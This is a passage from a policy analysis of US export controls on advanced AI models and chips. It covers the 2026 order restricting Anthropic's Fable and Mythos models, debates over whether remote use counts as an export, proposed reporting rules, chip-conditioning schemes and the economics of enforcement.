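Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Fable returned on July 1.

The effect of the three letters depended on who was using which model:

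| User | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| An American consumer in Ohio | No license needed, but no access from June 12 to July 1 | Not offered to consumers |
| A Canadian consumer in Toronto | License needed until June 30 | Not offered to consumers |
| An Indian citizen on a work visa at a listed US company | License needed until June 30 | Exempt from June 26 |
| A French citizen on a work visa at Anthropic | License needed until June 30 | Exempt from June 26 |
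| A foreign partner in Project Glasswing | License needed until June 30 | License needed until June 30, with access still under discussion with the government afterward |

The last row shows that the government kept some influence after the controls ended. On June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access.

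### Whether a model is "technology"

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One section of ECRA lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A provision of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Either power could support the order only if export law covered the models and letting a foreigner use them counted as exporting them.

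ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. A model's weights fit this definition most easily, but Lutnick's order named the models themselves. A control on weights would have affected only foreign employees with access to the weights, because Fable's weights stayed on the servers.

Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick did not cite the earlier control on weights, which BIS was not enforcing, or identify the items for which Fable or Mythos was supposed to be necessary. The EAR's definition of technology has contained the word "models" since at least 1996, but it was not written with AI models in mind.

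Rozenshtein suggests another basis for control, the model's answers. If Fable gave a user information needed to build a hacking tool that the EAR controls, that answer might itself be technology, and sending it to a foreign user would plainly release it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and that answers do not exist until someone asks for them. I would add that this theory covers only dangerous answers, and most of what people get from a chatbot has nothing to do with hacking.

 

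Anthropic might also have relied on the EAR's exemption for software that its owner has made widely available. Harvard Law Review describes this argument as plausible. The exemption fits Fable only loosely, because Anthropic let millions of people use the model but never published its weights or code.

### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick's order covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners inside the United States. The second part depends on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a release of technology or source code. In 2016, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user types a request and receives an answer but does not see the weights, design or source code.

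Three BIS advisory opinions also point against the order. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains them:

- **2009:** A company that rents out computing power is not the exporter of the data that a customer produces with it and sends abroad.
- **2011:** For the same reason, a cloud company does not need deemed-export licenses for foreign IT staff who can see its customers' controlled data.
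- **2014:** A customer who uses software in the cloud without downloading it has not received an export of that software.

The 2014 opinion is the closest match because it concerns software that people use without downloading, as they do a chatbot. The 2011 opinion helps Anthropic less than it seems to, because it concerns a customer's data, whereas Anthropic's foreign engineers may handle the company's own weights.

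Advisory opinions answer questions about particular facts, and BIS never meant these three to settle every case. In 2009 it also left in place a separate restriction on service providers who know that their service will directly assist certain prohibited activities. BIS could argue that none of the opinions considered a program that can write hacking tools for its users. That difference affects how dangerous the service is, but not whether the user has received the technology behind it. BIS also kept its earlier view of cloud computing in the November 2026 rule, five months after the order.

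The Commerce Department's best argument may rest on distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, access to the model gives away part of the technology.

Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled person can work backward from object code to something like the source, but the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that possibility does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answers a release either. Distillation also takes many questions, so it would be a better reason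 to limit suspicious accounts than to cut off a person in Toronto who asks ten questions a week.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, that would settle part of this dispute. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets BIS control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item through a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

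The bill's supporters believed that BIS lacked this power. Its House sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access" under the laws and regulations as written (Office of Rep. Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote use of advanced chips. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the Anthropic order went beyond existing law.

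This evidence is useful but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and a court would give limited weight to what members said in 2026 about a statute from 2018. Still, the Commerce Department would have had trouble explaining why Congress was working on a new power if the old one was enough.

The bill would have made much of the order easier to defend. It would reach a foreign student in Boston using a model on a server in Virginia, because the student and the server are in different places. But the government would still have to show that the model was an item covered by ECRA. The bill would also require the Secretary to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access. It does not mention letters to individual companies, so the Secretary might be able to issue another order like the one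 to Anthropic without telling the committees first.

The bill was still in the Senate on June 25, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it, and it does not appear to have become law since.

### Whether a risk from foreign spies supports a worldwide ban

The military-intelligence provision targets particular users in particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a license for every foreign person, including Canadians, Britons and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that is-informed letters usually concern specific buyers and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

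That breadth has a practical purpose, since a control limited to users in China would be easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada or use someone else's. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any powerful online service. It also does not explain why citizenship was the right test, since a spy can use an American's account too.

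The emerging-technology power is not limited to certain countries, but it raises a procedural question. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said ECRA requires before identifying an emerging technology. In the same letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked what would be grounds for lifting the order. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said an is-informed letter did not require one.

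The order's legal basis was strongest for its least important restriction, the one on foreign employees' access to the weights. It was weakest for excluding ordinary foreign users, which is what led to the shutdown. Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter was public, found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use was an export.

### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos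 5*, 2026). It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that the model was "informational material", which a separate sanctions statute protects from government restrictions.

A week later the Commerce Department lifted the order, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. The company could argue that its case should continue because Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. No court appears to have ruled as of early December 2026, so the legal theory remains untested. The department could use it again, and the next developer would face the same choice between obeying at once and risking criminal penalties to find out whether the order was lawful.

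### What "voluntary" came to mean

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a "covered frontier model" before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Classified tests of hacking ability determine which models are covered. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until August 1 to work out the details.

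The President also stated that nothing in that part of the order authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of this promise. The action did not strictly contradict it, because Lutnick relied on export law and not on the executive order, but that distinction would have done little to reassure a developer deciding whether to cooperate.

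OpenAI was the first to face that decision after the Anthropic order. It showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before launching them on June 26. At the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

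No public order compelled OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress infers that the company had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is likely but hard to prove, since OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. It sells services to the Defense Department, and it said it wanted to help develop a repeatable process for future releases. At the least, a request was enough, coming two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that declined one.

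In July, a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

Cooperation did not protect Anthropic from those tools, however. The company had let the government test Fable before its release and, if the person close to the company was right, had received the government's approval. It still lost the model three days after launch. Taking part in the voluntary review may lower a developer's risk of receiving an order, but the government does not promise to stand by the result.

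The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by October 13. Conner (2026) wrote that day, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to any plan for international disclosure, because if the framework restricts such sharing, an American developer might need Washington's permission to show a model to an allied government's testers.

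In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it used, what legal powers it relied on and how a company could appeal (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). They also asked how the administration recorded any changes to a model that its officials had requested under threat of export controls. Without such records, it would be hard to establish later what a company had agreed to do.

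### Duties or a truce

Spencer Fane describes the June 30 letter as a ceasefire, which fits its legal effect. Lutnick's two later letters removed the need for a license, first for some users of Mythos and then for everyone, rather than granting Anthropic one. Anthropic's commitments are therefore not license conditions in the usual sense. A data center approved under the 2024 program violates the EAR if it misses a half-yearly report, and may have to pay a fine. If Anthropic fails to report malicious activity, the Commerce Department may require a license again, which is the only consequence mentioned in public accounts of the letter.

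The commitments are also vague. Anthropic's own June 30 announcement is more detailed. The company said it would:

- give designated officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the government's testers
- quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for testing
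- let officials see its reports on threats before it publishes them
- set up teams for joint research and supply a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing
- work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

These promises cover several things a government would want to know, and some continue work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. But the company did not say how many days "quickly" allows, how large a jailbreak has to be before it is "significant", or how early the access will be. An official and a company lawyer could therefore read the same promise differently in good faith. It is also unclear how much of the list belongs to the commitments in Lutnick's letter. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed.

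The threat behind the promises is still serious. The order took Anthropic's best models offline for 18 days, weeks after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. An ordinary fine would probably have cost it less. Anthropic has strong reason to avoid a second order, and it can expect to need the government's goodwill each time it releases a model.

Officials can hardly use such a large penalty for a small offense. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak two weeks late, the Commerce Department would have to choose between a complaint and an order that might cut off hundreds of millions of users. Issuing the order would also risk a court examining the department's legal theory. For routine reports, a modest fine that the department was willing to impose would probably be more effective.

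Lutnick's other ground for restoring the controls, a change in circumstances, makes the bargain less valuable to Anthropic. The company could keep every promise and still face the controls again because a new administration took office or a researcher found another jailbreak. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for such a change and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

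The Commerce Department could have created firmer duties by keeping the license requirement and issuing Anthropic a license to serve foreign users, on condition that it reported serious jailbreaks within a fixed number of days. Breaching that condition would itself have been a violation. Mayer Brown suggests a more general approach, in which BIS would publish a control on models above stated technical thresholds, so that every developer would know whether the control covered its models. Both approaches would still need a court to accept that remote use of a model is an export, or Congress to say so in law.

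The truce has held so far. On September 2, Lutnick told Axios (2026) that the administration trusted Anthropic and that the company had "done what we asked". He may well have been right, but because the terms are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether he meant that Anthropic had filed every required report or only that the dispute was over.

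## Which developers and what information the conditions reach

Anthropic's promises of June 2026 concerned its own models because the government had restricted those models. Most export conditions, however, apply to chips. These conditions can support a disclosure scheme only if they reach the companies that train the most capable models and make those companies report what a rival wants to know. The leading American developers train largely on chips installed in the United States, and nobody needs an export license to sell or rent those chips to them.

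### Where the computing power is

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. It bases these estimates on customs records and production data. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

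Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and computes at about the same speed. Applying Epoch's shares to that total gives roughly 12.3 million in the United States, 1.7 million in China and 3.1 million elsewhere.

Most of the chips used in the United States are imported, since factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. When a chip goes from Taiwan to Texas, BIS has no license to which it could attach a condition. Taiwan's government could in principle demand disclosures before letting the chips leave, but it is unlikely to try because it depends on the United States for its defense.

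BIS's chip licenses cover well under 28 percent of the world's AI computing power. Buyers in most allied countries and the approved recipients in the UAE need no license. American companies building in Malaysia or Brazil are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Smuggled chips come with no conditions, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that they made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

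A chip's location does not reveal who uses it, because many large systems are available remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Ownership is not a much better guide, because most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The US government could find out where most AI chips are by asking those five companies, but it would also have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic how they were using the chips.

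### Four parties and a chain of contracts

A condition can bind the company that sells the chips, the owner of the data center, the tenant that rents the computing power or the developer that trains the model. Chip licenses bind the seller most directly. The seller knows how many chips it shipped and to whom, but it knows less about the models than the other three do. The data center's owner also knows who rents the chips, and can probably tell from power use and network traffic when thousands of them spend weeks on a single job. The tenant, which may be the developer or a company that resells computing power, should know roughly what the job is. Only the developer knows what the finished model can do and what went wrong in testing.

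Sometimes one company fills all these roles. Google designs chips, installs them in its own data centers and trains its Gemini models on them. When it does this in the United States, it exports nothing, so BIS has no sale to approve.

Where there is an export, BIS can try to pass a duty from the seller to the developer by contract. Suppose it lets Nvidia send 50,000 chips to a Malaysian company that will rent them to an American AI developer. It could proceed as follows:

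1. BIS makes the license conditional on a quarterly report about any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on these chips.
2. Nvidia tells the Malaysian company about the condition in writing and has it sign an acknowledgment.
3. The Malaysian company puts the duty in its rental contract, with a right to cut off a tenant that fails to report.
4. The developer sends its reports straight to BIS, so that the Malaysian company, which may also rent to its competitors, never sees its plans.

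Parts of this chain already exist. Sellers of H200s have to check on their buyers' cloud customers, and Nvidia has set its own limit on data centers' Chinese revenue.

Enforcement is weakest against the developer. BIS can punish a party to the license for breaking a condition, but a developer that has only signed a rental contract is accountable to the data center, which would have to evict a major customer over a missing report. BIS could avoid this problem by naming the developer in the license as an end user and addressing the condition to it.

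It is harder to get information about training done elsewhere. If the developer trains its models in Texas and uses the Malaysian chips only to answer customers' questions, it can truthfully report that it trained nothing in Malaysia. BIS could instead require anyone who rents the chips to report on all its training, wherever it takes place. But a developer with most of its computing power at home might give up the Malaysian chips rather than comply. It might also challenge the requirement in court, since ECRA entitles the Commerce Secretary only to information necessary to carry out export law.

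In the AI Diffusion Rule and the H200 rule, BIS asked for facts about American operations because it needed them to calculate an export limit. It could do the same here, for example by tying the number of chips a developer may install abroad to the size of its largest training run in the United States. A judge might find that link contrived, but BIS could show that the export limit depended on the reported size.

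Controls on models reach developers more directly than controls on chips do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the end of the AI Diffusion Rule left the underlying legal authority intact. BIS could therefore control the weights of advanced models again and ask about a model's abilities before granting a license. A developer could avoid applying by keeping the weights in the United States and giving only Americans access, but that would be awkward for a company with foreign researchers and data centers abroad. BIS could reach more developers if a court accepted that letting foreigners use a model over the internet is an export.

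Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* identifies federal procurement and government contracts as sources of government influence besides export law. A developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon could agree to disclosures as part of the sale, whether or not it exports anything.

### Which facts the government receives

A Chinese official trying to judge American AI development would probably want to know where the large clusters are, what large training runs are under way, what dangerous things the models can do, what serious incidents have happened and how well the developers protect their weights. The table shows how much of this information the US government would get from each of the main arrangements.

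| Fact | Data Center VEU, October 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Anthropic's commitments, June 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of large clusters | Yes, for approved sites | Yes, for approved companies | Probably; terms unpublished | Partly: the buyer and its security | No | Partly: American companies' chips in five countries, and licensed sites |
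| Large training runs | Partly: a general account of use | Only if the run needed a license | Unpublished | No | No | No, though applicants identify large Chinese customers |
| Dangerous capabilities | No | No | Unpublished | No | Yes, through early access for testing | No |
| Serious incidents | Partly: security incidents, under the site's own plan | Partly: lost or stolen chips and security failures | Unpublished | No | Yes, for significant jailbreaks and misuse | No |
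| Security of weights | Partly: general site security | Yes, in a yearly outside assessment | Unpublished | Partly: the seller certifies limits on transfers | No regular report | No |

The published chip conditions are best at showing where the hardware is. None would reliably reveal a large training run, which would be a rival's earliest warning of a more powerful model. The Data Center VEU comes closest, but it has apparently never been used.

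Only Anthropic has publicly agreed to let officials examine what its models can do as part of a settlement over export controls. It did not say whether the early access it promised covers models it never intends to release. A rival might worry most about those models, since it could not test them itself.

The government also can't combine the columns to get complete information about one developer, because the columns apply to different companies. BIS might know how many chips are at an approved site in India and the results of tests on a model trained in the United States. The chip conditions in the table would have given BIS no information about a model that Google trained in Iowa.

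### The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024

BIS once planned to collect most of these facts from every large developer in the country. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have applied to American companies and to anyone else located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS each quarter if they were doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations
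- acquiring a cluster, linked by a fast network, that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H200s at 16-bit precision.

BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and how the model had done in "red-team" tests, in which experts try to make it behave harmfully. BIS could also have asked about other risks to safety or national security, possibly including incidents. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

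BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries that national defense depends on. BIS had long used the law to survey military suppliers. To use export law instead, BIS would have had to connect each question to an export. A company that trains a model in Texas and shares it with no foreigners exports nothing, even if the model is dangerous. Under the Defense Production Act, BIS could argue more simply that the armed forces would come to rely on advanced AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply it and whether it was safe and reliable.

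Critics replied that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies in emergencies, and that BIS was stretching it to supervise software. No court had to decide whether they were right. The proposal carried out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggested that the revoked order could still be a basis for future regulation, and called chip export controls the "toothier part" of American policy on advanced AI.

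Anyone who willfully ignores a survey under the Defense Production Act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The prison term might worry an executive, but the fine would be negligible for a company that spends billions on chips, and losing an export license could cost the company far more.

The government could use both laws together by requiring the reports under the Defense Production Act, so that they cover domestic training, and considering a company's reporting record when it applies for export licenses. BIS already considers the reliability of every party to an application, so a company that had lied to it about a training run would be less likely to get a license. This approach would still depend on a president who wanted the reports and on Congress continuing to renew the act.

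### Making chips conditional on safety

Several researchers have proposed going further and making access to advanced chips depend on how a country or company develops AI.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, begins with domestic regulation, under which a government would let a company build up a large stock of advanced chips only if it accepted oversight, including notice of large training runs, security standards and independent tests. An international agency would then check that each country enforced such rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, member states would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to countries that failed the check.

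Belfield would introduce this in stages. Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could begin by reporting chip transfers to a registry. Inspectors would later audit some transfers at random, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Manufacturers would add security features to new chips. In the last stage, members would cut off countries that had not joined. The threat should be effective because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile for long.

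Belfield concedes that the agreement could encourage smuggling, antagonize China and divide the world into two classes of state, as the nuclear treaty did, but replies that the existing controls already do much of this and that the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in. This is a fair defense of the agreement as a policy toward chip buyers, but it is less convincing as a defense of the agreement as a way to make developers disclose information, because the developers a rival most wants to know about are American. If Washington refused to regulate them, the other members would have to stop chips from reaching the United States, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan or the Netherlands doing so.

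In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar plan with an added incentive. Member states would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits with poorer members and keep dangerous capabilities away from nonmembers. Each government would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find out who might be training advanced models. International experts and other members would check its work, and a member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI software.

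O'Keefe acknowledges that this works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith, and that governments may be tempted to regulate their national champions leniently. The license-free chips for American developers in the UAE give some reason for that worry. Expulsion would also be a weak threat against a country with its own advanced chips. O'Keefe wrote that China's success in making them would seriously weaken the plan unless China was a member.

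Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, puts the condition in the chip itself. Under this "safety-conditioned export framework", manufacturers would build in tamper-resistant modules that record how a chip is used, and governments would reward them with access to more markets. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

- The chips produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
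- The most capable models run only on registered systems, so that nobody can secretly copy them.
- Each chip regularly confirms that it is following the rules, and loses some of its abilities if it misses a check.

The record of training runs would provide information that the existing chip conditions mostly miss. If manufacturers put the modules in every new chip, the record would also cover chips that never leave the United States. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington policy institute, recommended using conditional export licenses to encourage manufacturers to develop such features.

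It would be hard to persuade foreign buyers to buy the chips, because the modules might let another government watch or disable their computers. Beijing objected to the H20 on the mere suspicion that it contained such a device. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, but China would presumably want to be one of them, and Washington would find that hard to accept. The modules would also not affect the millions of chips already in use.

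Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set size. Export controls and production quotas would limit who could get enough chips, a global registry would track the chips, and audits would look for violations. They mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used twice that. A ceiling this low would therefore ban the leading companies' work, which would give them more reason to hide a training run than a reporting requirement would.

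### Chinese chips and Chinese models

All these schemes give buyers some reason to turn to other suppliers. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* warns that blanket restrictions push demand toward foreign suppliers and encourage manufacturers to design products without American components. It favors looser rules for chips with built-in security features, which would make cooperation more attractive.

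For now, few buyers could switch to Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. O'Keefe's worry about Chinese chips looks less pressing than it did in 2024, but it could quickly become pressing again if China overcame its memory shortage.

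Chinese models are a more immediate alternative. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many different models. In 2026 they accounted for about 61 percent of usage among its top models, according to Lawfare. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes independent measures that put Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models. Sharma argues that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the products and services around them. A user who downloads the weights doesn't need the US government's permission and can run the model without its developer's knowledge.

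OpenRouter's users probably switch models more readily than most, since the service is designed for switching. Epoch AI also finds that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Customers who pay the most have mostly stayed with American models. But the OpenRouter figures show that many people will use a Chinese model when it is good enough and cheaper or easier to get.

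Gomes fears that restrictions will move AI use to places where nobody can monitor it. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that their employees were using AI tools the company had banned. Countries might react similarly if the United States made its models and chips too hard to get. American officials would then know less about how people used AI abroad.

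Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, so withholding chips hurts them less than it used to. It cites DeepSeek, which produced highly competitive models with limited computing power. This weakens the threat of withholding chips from Chinese companies, but the largest American developers are still buying and renting as many chips as they can. They would probably not do so if better algorithms could replace chips.

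Substitution threatens conditions on customers more than it threatens duties on American developers. A bank in Jakarta can replace an American model with a Chinese one such as Kimi, but OpenAI can't train its next model on Huawei chips, because Huawei makes too few of them and the best ones go to Chinese buyers. Customers would also have little reason to leave OpenAI if it had to send the government a confidential report every quarter, whereas Anthropic's customers had good reason to leave in June 2026, when an export order cut them off from its best models overnight.

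## Whether the conditions can be enforced once the chips are delivered

Export conditions cover only some of the companies a rival would want to know about, and the companies they cover may not comply. BIS can withhold the chips before delivery, but afterward it has to discover a breach and impose a loss large enough to matter to the company. The law allows heavy penalties, but BIS has had about a dozen officers abroad to look for breaches.

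### The penalties

BIS can fine a company for breaking the rules without proving intent. The maximum fine, according to Baker McKenzie, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department set the dollar figure in January 2025. It still applies because Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to skip that year's increase.

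The maximum fine on a $600 million shipment of chips is therefore $1.2 billion. The maximum for a missing report is less clear. If BIS could tie the report to a particular shipment, the larger limit might apply. Otherwise the company would risk a fine of at most $374,474, about the price of a dozen H200s.

If the breach was willful, the Justice Department can prosecute. ECRA allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and prison terms of up to 20 years. An executive in California has to take those penalties seriously, but the manager of a data center in Johor may not have to unless Malaysia would extradite the manager.

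David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, told Congress that ECRA's fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* notes that the law on arms exports allows up to $1.2 million per violation. BIS's penalties nevertheless rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law, which also reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, said administrative penalties had already doubled again in 2026. The equipment maker Applied Materials recently settled for $252 million.

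BIS can also cut a company off from American technology, and for this it often has less to prove. It has four main ways to do so, roughly in order of severity:

1. It can suspend or revoke the license or VEU approval, which stops any shipments still to come under it.
2. It can refuse the company's next application, citing its record.
3. With other departments, it can put a foreign company on the Entity List if they have reason to believe that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a license to sell to it, and BIS usually refuses.
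4. It can issue a denial order, which bars the company from dealing in anything subject to US export rules. In urgent cases BIS can do this without a hearing, for up to 180 days at a time.

None of these measures gets the chips back. A denial order comes closest to reducing their value, because it also forbids other companies from servicing American equipment the violator already has. Chips in a data center break down, so a large cluster would probably become harder to run each month without repairs or replacement parts.

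BIS used a denial order to punish false reports in 2018. ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, had admitted selling American equipment to Iran and told BIS that it had disciplined the staff responsible. In fact it had paid most of them their bonuses. BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, and within a month ZTE said that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened on the company's behalf. In July BIS lifted the order after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted a compliance team chosen by the US government. The order was effective because ZTE needed American parts every week, but the case showed that a company backed by a powerful government can get such an order lifted through negotiation.

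### When it pays to comply

A simple calculation shows why the need for future supplies matters so much. Let *C* be what a company gives up by obeying a condition, *p* the chance that BIS discovers a breach and punishes it, and *L* the loss the company would then suffer. A company that cares only about money complies if

*C* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose a foreign cloud company has to report on its customers and turn some of them away, at a total cost of $40 million (*C*). If it were punished for not complying, its loss (*L*) would be the fines plus the profit it expects from chips that have not yet arrived. BIS could collect at most $20 million in fines because the company has few assets in the United States. Dividing *C* by *L* gives the lowest chance of punishment that would make the company comply.

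| The company's position | Future profit at risk | Total loss (*L*) | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waiting for a large order | $380 million | $400 million | 10% |
| Half the order has arrived | $190 million | $210 million | 19% |
| Another supplier could replace most of the order | $60 million | $80 million | 50% |
| Nothing more on order | $0 | $20 million | Impossible (over 100%) |

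If the real chance of punishment is 15 percent, the company obeys the license conditions while it waits for its chips and stops by the time half of them have arrived.

This suggests delivering chips in stages, as the United States has done in the Gulf. The leverage also lasts longer than the table implies. Chips go out of date within a few years, and a cloud company that wants to stay in business will need new ones, so a buyer with nothing on order today may still want a license from BIS next year.

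Erratic policy has the same effect as early delivery. If the company thinks it has an even chance of losing its chips whatever it does, only half of the $380 million depends on its behavior, and the required chance of punishment again rises to 19 percent.

For an AI developer, *C* could be much larger than the cost of filling in a form. Suppose that admitting a dangerous test result would delay a model's launch and cost the developer $500 million. If the punishment for hiding the result cost $400 million, the developer would still be better off hiding it, even if punishment were certain. The government could raise the penalty, but it might do better to lower *C* by promising not to delay a launch merely because of what a company had disclosed. It would give up some of its power to act on dangerous results so that developers would report them.

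The calculation leaves out the risk of prison, damage to reputation and most people's reluctance to sign a false statement. All three deter a well-known American developer more than a little-known company set up abroad to buy chips.

### How BIS discovers a breach

CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own admissions and visits to buyers abroad. During these visits, called end-use checks, an officer compares what is at the site with what the license allows.

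Few people are available to make the checks. In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). At a later hearing, a member of Congress said that the agency had been operating with "only 11" (Lokmat Times). BIS made somewhat more than a thousand checks a year in the early 2020s, some of them by sending officials from the United States. The checks covered all kinds of goods, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, told a Senate committee that the agency had made a record number of checks in 2023, and that the overwhelming majority concerned Russian and Iranian evasion or goods bound for China.

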